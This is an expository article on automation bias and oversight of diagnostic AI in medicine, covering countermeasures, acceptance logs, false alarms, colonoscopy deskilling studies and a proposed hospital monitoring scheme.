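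Schlicker and colleagues suggest testing training in which clinicians have a clearly defined role as overseers. Radiologists could practise on a set of the model's real errors, with immediate feedback, while a comparison group spent the same time on a general course. Both groups would read new cases with right and wrong advice some weeks later, because radiologists will almost certainly be more careful on the day of the course. Training takes staff time once or twice a year rather than on every case, so even a modest lasting effect could be worthwhile.

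### Incentives

Besides accuracy, doctors and hospitals have legal reasons to adopt some of these measures. In a mock-jury study of 282 people, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output. A hospital's lawyers may therefore favour having radiologists record a reading before they see the AI's output, even though this takes longer.

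Patients may also favour clinicians making their own assessment before using AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes experiments with written scenarios in which people disliked a physician's use of diagnostic AI unless the physician had first formed an independent assessment. Their willingness to follow the physician's advice changed less.

These incentives reward the procedure whether or not it improves care. A radiologist who expects a lawsuit could glance at the scan, record a reading and then rely on the AI as before. The record could also count against her if she finds a mass and then changes her answer after seeing the AI's "benign" label, because the hospital would have evidence that she had been right the first time. That might discourage her from changing a reading even when the AI is right.

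The effects below come from different tasks and different comparisons, so their sizes do not rank the countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Main evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-second reading | No clear difference in overall score from AI-first reading (Everett and colleagues). Lay people's advantage mostly disappeared once they saw wrong advice (Agudo and colleagues) | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per written case; the AI may copy the clinician's answer |
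| Forced first judgement with a failing AI | No overall gain in accuracy (Schlicker and colleagues) | Slower reading; clinicians may cling to wrong answers or lose confidence in right ones |
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | 7.6 points higher scores (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | Green lights on errors that the models share; many false alarms when errors are rare |
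| Plain-language explanations | Lay people gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice (Xu and colleagues) | More deference to a wrong answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher accuracy than no AI (Spitzer and colleagues) | More to read; wrong advice was about as persuasive as without the reasoning |
| AI critique | Higher scores with a system that included critique (Everett and colleagues) | The trial did not test critique separately; clinicians may ignore sound comments |
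| Selective display | Indirect support from lay people's mistakes on low-confidence cases | Hides some right answers; clinicians may check the visible ones less |
| Training | Flawed advice still misled AI-trained physicians (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*) | Staff time; no untrained group for comparison |

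## Observation of AI in routine care

A countermeasure that works in an experiment can fail in a hospital where staff are short of time or have learned to ignore the software. Once a system is in use, a hospital can look for such problems in the software's logs, audits of finished cases and incident reports. These records cover real patients and can run for years, so they can show changes that a one-day test would miss. But they rarely include the clinician's judgement before she saw the AI's output.

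### What acceptance logs leave out

Suppose an AI answers 2,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 95% of them right, and the log shows that clinicians accepted 95% of its answers. The matching rates are reassuring only if the 100 answers the clinicians rejected were the 100 the AI got wrong.

| Answers that clinicians rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
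| The 100 wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 picked at random | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| 100 right ones | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The AI alone would have made 100 errors. Clinicians who reject its answers at random end up with nearly twice as many, even though they accept the same share of answers as clinicians who catch every mistake.

A log would also record an override for the radiologist who settled on category 3, and an acceptance for a colleague who chose category 2 before seeing that the software had suggested it.

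Acceptance rates also vary a lot between clinicians. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* tested a language-model assistant with three radiologists, who accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of its suggestions. The third radiologist may have been more careful, or may just have preferred their own wording.

A system's acceptance rate leaves out people who have stopped using it. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* describes a year's use of software that looks for blocked brain arteries in stroke patients. Fifty-four people logged in at least once. Logins tended to decline over the year, although 56 of the software's 92 alerts were correct. Hospitals should therefore record how often clinicians open the output as well as how often they agree with it.

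Reading times are easy to log but hard to interpret. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. AI reduced their reading time by an average of 1.5 seconds per X-ray, and only on those where it had found nothing. The radiologists may have been checking those images less, like the Danish ophthalmologists with their green photographs. The average could reflect a slightly quicker look at every image or a much quicker look at a few. To find out whether this matters, a hospital would have to examine reading times for images that the AI had wrongly cleared.

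### When the clinician and the AI are both wrong

Disagreements between a clinician and an AI attract attention because someone has to resolve them. If a radiologist and an AI both miss a fracture, nobody has a reason to look again. Studies often leave out these shared errors. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, sorts disagreements by who was right, which necessarily omits the cancers that both missed.

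*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) provides enough figures to calculate the misses shared by radiologists and AI software at a hospital in Budapest. In November 2023, the radiologists read injury X-rays without AI, and the researchers later ran the software on the same images. By February 2024, the radiologists could choose to consult the software.

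| | November, no access to AI | February, optional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 621 | 567 |
| Found only by the AI | 63 | 57 |
| Found only by radiologists | 71 | 37 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 0 |

In November, radiologists missed 63 of the 545 fractures that the AI found, or 11.6%. In February, when they could have seen the AI's findings, they missed 57 of 530, or 10.8%. The software seems to have made very little difference. Radiologists may have ignored it or never opened it, and the hospital did not log which.

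In February, the clinicians found all 37 fractures that the AI had missed, so there is no sign that they were falsely reassured when the AI flagged no fracture. But the count of zero shared misses may be too low. An expert reviewed the disagreements again to refine the list of true fractures, so a fracture that both the clinicians and the AI had missed was less likely to be found. A better audit would have someone reread a random sample of the cases where they agreed, without seeing either answer.

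### When most alerts are false

As in the earlier breast-screening example, even accurate software raises mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for detecting blocked brain arteries at an American emergency department. Over 27 days, doctors scanned 48 patients, two of whom had a blockage. The tool flagged both and four others, so 67% of its alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95% to 98% of alerts were correct, but roughly half of the patients it studied had a blockage. Radiologists thought the tool inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

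Scaringi and colleagues blame a cognitive bias for the radiologists' view that most alerts were false, because the tool's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 92%, as advertised. With that accuracy, about 93% of its alerts would be correct if half of all patients had a blockage, but the radiologists were right about the alerts they saw. The sensitivity was also based on only two patients, too few to give a reliable estimate of how many strokes the tool would catch. The better argument for keeping it is that four false alarms in a month take little time to check.

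The effect on trust may depend on whether the software raises an alert. A guide to performance measures in the *ESR Essentials* series gives the example of software that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, at a hospital where 3% of patients have one. Among 10,000 scans, the figures work out as follows:

| | Clot | No clot | Share of these outputs that are wrong |
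|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 282 | 485 | 63% |
| Software finds nothing | 18 | 9,215 | 0.2% |

A radiologist who uses this software learns that its alerts are usually wrong and that it almost never misses a clot in the scans it leaves unflagged. She could come to dismiss alerts too readily and rely too much on the software when it raises none. The lack of an alert is weaker evidence than it seems, because 97% of these patients have no clot anyway.

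*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) surveyed 65 radiologists about their routine use of software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were acceptably infrequent. About half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. Software cannot correct radiologists' mistakes if they trust it only when it agrees with them, but its agreement can make them more confident when both are wrong.

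Four of the 65 admitted to looking less carefully after a negative result. The true number is probably higher, since few doctors like to report this and some may not notice they do it.

Sepsis alerts have a similar problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a model by Epic, a medical record software company, on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The alert threshold was set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version, so most alerts were still false alarms.

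According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from an Epic sepsis model in 2023. Ignoring false alarms is sensible if staff can recognise them, but if they respond to 13% of alerts without regard to which are true, they also ignore 87% of the true ones.

The same article reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% when it used data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent performance came from the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who orders a culture and then feels more certain after seeing an alert may be treating her own suspicion as independent evidence.

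Routine use can therefore produce underreliance. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists followed many wrong suggestions after seeing ten correct ones. A radiologist whose first six alerts include four false ones has good reason to trust the AI less. But the task and the form of the advice also differ between the two situations, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from false alarms.

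### Does unaided skill decline?

A wrong AI suggestion shifts a clinician's answer more when her own judgement is weaker, even if she weighs the advice correctly. In the earlier example, the pathologist's typical error was 15 points and the AI's was 10, so the best weight on the AI was 0.69. If her typical error grew to 20 points, the best weight would rise to 0.80. An AI estimate that was 30 points too high would then raise her answer by 24 points instead of 21.

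Two studies have tested whether doctors who have used AI in colonoscopy become worse at finding growths without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a decline at four Polish centres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change at three Norwegian clinics.

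| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13 (12 physicians and a surgeon), 6 of them experienced |
| Colonoscopies compared without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later ones took place | On days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
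| Detection without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

The Norwegian study covered 5,013 colonoscopies in all, including 1,739 with AI.

The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) in the Polish study is large for doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had used the AI for only about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Motivation and focus could decline much faster than skill.

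Other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), says the heavier workload could be responsible.

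The results with AI also give some reason for doubt. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before. It is a little surprising that they did no better with the AI if relying on it was the only change. A change in the patients or the workload would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, however, so this is only weak evidence.

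The Norwegian result is a good reason to doubt a large, lasting loss. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, is outside that interval.

The Norwegian study could still have missed a temporary or more limited effect. Doctors who knew that the AI was gone may have gone back to searching for themselves, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected the same problem if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas. Missing mainly tiny adenomas would fit the Polish data, in which the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

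Less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no clear lasting gain or loss. The doctors also gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. In radiology, AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from a 2026 congress, describes trainees who could no longer report confidently after an AI system went offline. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, but a hospital that withdraws a system should plan for it.

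In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other tasks rather than simply getting worse. For example, an endoscopist who relies on AI to spot polyps might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this shift is dangerous only if the hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials. Such trials would need a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which neither study had.

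### Why incident reports seldom show anchoring

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. In principle, harm to a patient whose doctor accepted a wrong AI output should therefore appear in the FDA's public database of these reports. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021. They classified 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with its use, but the problems with use were about four times as likely to involve harm.

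The 7% does not show that use errors are rare, because people can report one only after discovering that the diagnosis was wrong and linking it to the software. If a cancer appears a year after a clear mammogram, the hospital may treat it as an ordinary missed cancer. To make the link, an investigator needs to know what the software displayed, which version was running and whether the radiologist looked at the output. This information is easily missing. In the fracture study, for example, both the radiologist and the AI missed a small wrist fracture in a 41-year-old woman, but nothing in the published account shows that the AI influenced the radiologist, who may have read the X-ray without it.

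Anchoring is even harder to report because the person who anchored usually doesn't know it. Interviews after a validation test seldom reveal anchoring for the same reason.

Doctors also have reasons not to report errors they made by following AI. A radiologist who reports that she followed a wrong suggestion admits that she missed something. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32% of respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. Sánchez notes that responsibility for an AI's output is spread across developers, hospitals and users. The manufacturer can blame the doctor's final decision, the doctor can blame the model, and neither may describe the event as a use error.

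A hospital should not treat a lack of incident reports as evidence of safety. Reports are more useful as individual warnings, since one well-documented case can reveal a confusing screen or a type of image on which the model fails.

### A monitoring scheme

A hospital can collect the missing first judgements by running a small, continuous version of the screening trial proposed earlier. For mammography, the scheme could work like this:

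1. The software selects 5% of examinations at random and hides its output until the radiologist has recorded a category.
2. It stores that category, its own output, its version number and the radiologist's final category.
3. The hospital later adds the outcome, from biopsies and from cancers diagnosed over the next year or two.
4. An analyst calculates the rates of overreliance, underreliance and negative consultation described earlier.

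*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a reader study, recorded clinicians' first diagnoses as well as their final ones, which revealed changes that a log of final answers would have missed. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, and clinicians switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. The final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they switched and 32% of those where they did not, so they would have done better to switch more often. They abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, but the AI had agreed with them in 33 of those cases, so at most 13 of the losses could have come from following wrong advice.

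The scheme produces results faster when the AI errs more often. If it errs in 5% of cases, 1,000 sampled cases will include about 50 errors. At the earlier rate of one false reassurance in 2,000 mammograms, a hospital that reads 20,000 a year would sample 1,000 of them and see such an error about once every two years, so hospitals would have to pool their data. Among a million mammograms, the 5% sample would contain about 25 false reassurances. If radiologists first found 20 of those cancers and then changed six to benign, the rate of negative consultation would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. This estimate is imprecise but would be enough to justify changing the display.

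The first readings also provide a continuous record of unaided skill, without the long gap between measurements in the Norwegian study. In colonoscopy, the AI marks live video, so the doctor cannot give a first answer for the whole examination. The hospital can instead switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and keep doing so for years. It would need about 830 colonoscopies without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

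Hospital records already give a rough indication of a clinician's first judgement about sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture as a sign that a clinician suspected it. An alert that comes after such an order cannot have caused the suspicion. For chatbots, the record system could occasionally prompt doctors to enter their leading diagnosis before the chat opens.

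Recording a first judgement may change radiologists' behaviour, because they will know when the AI output is hidden and may read those images more carefully. Comparing final decisions in the sampled cases with those in ordinary cases would show whether this affects their decisions. The hospital should also promise not to use the results to discipline radiologists, so that they have no extra reason to stick to a first reading.
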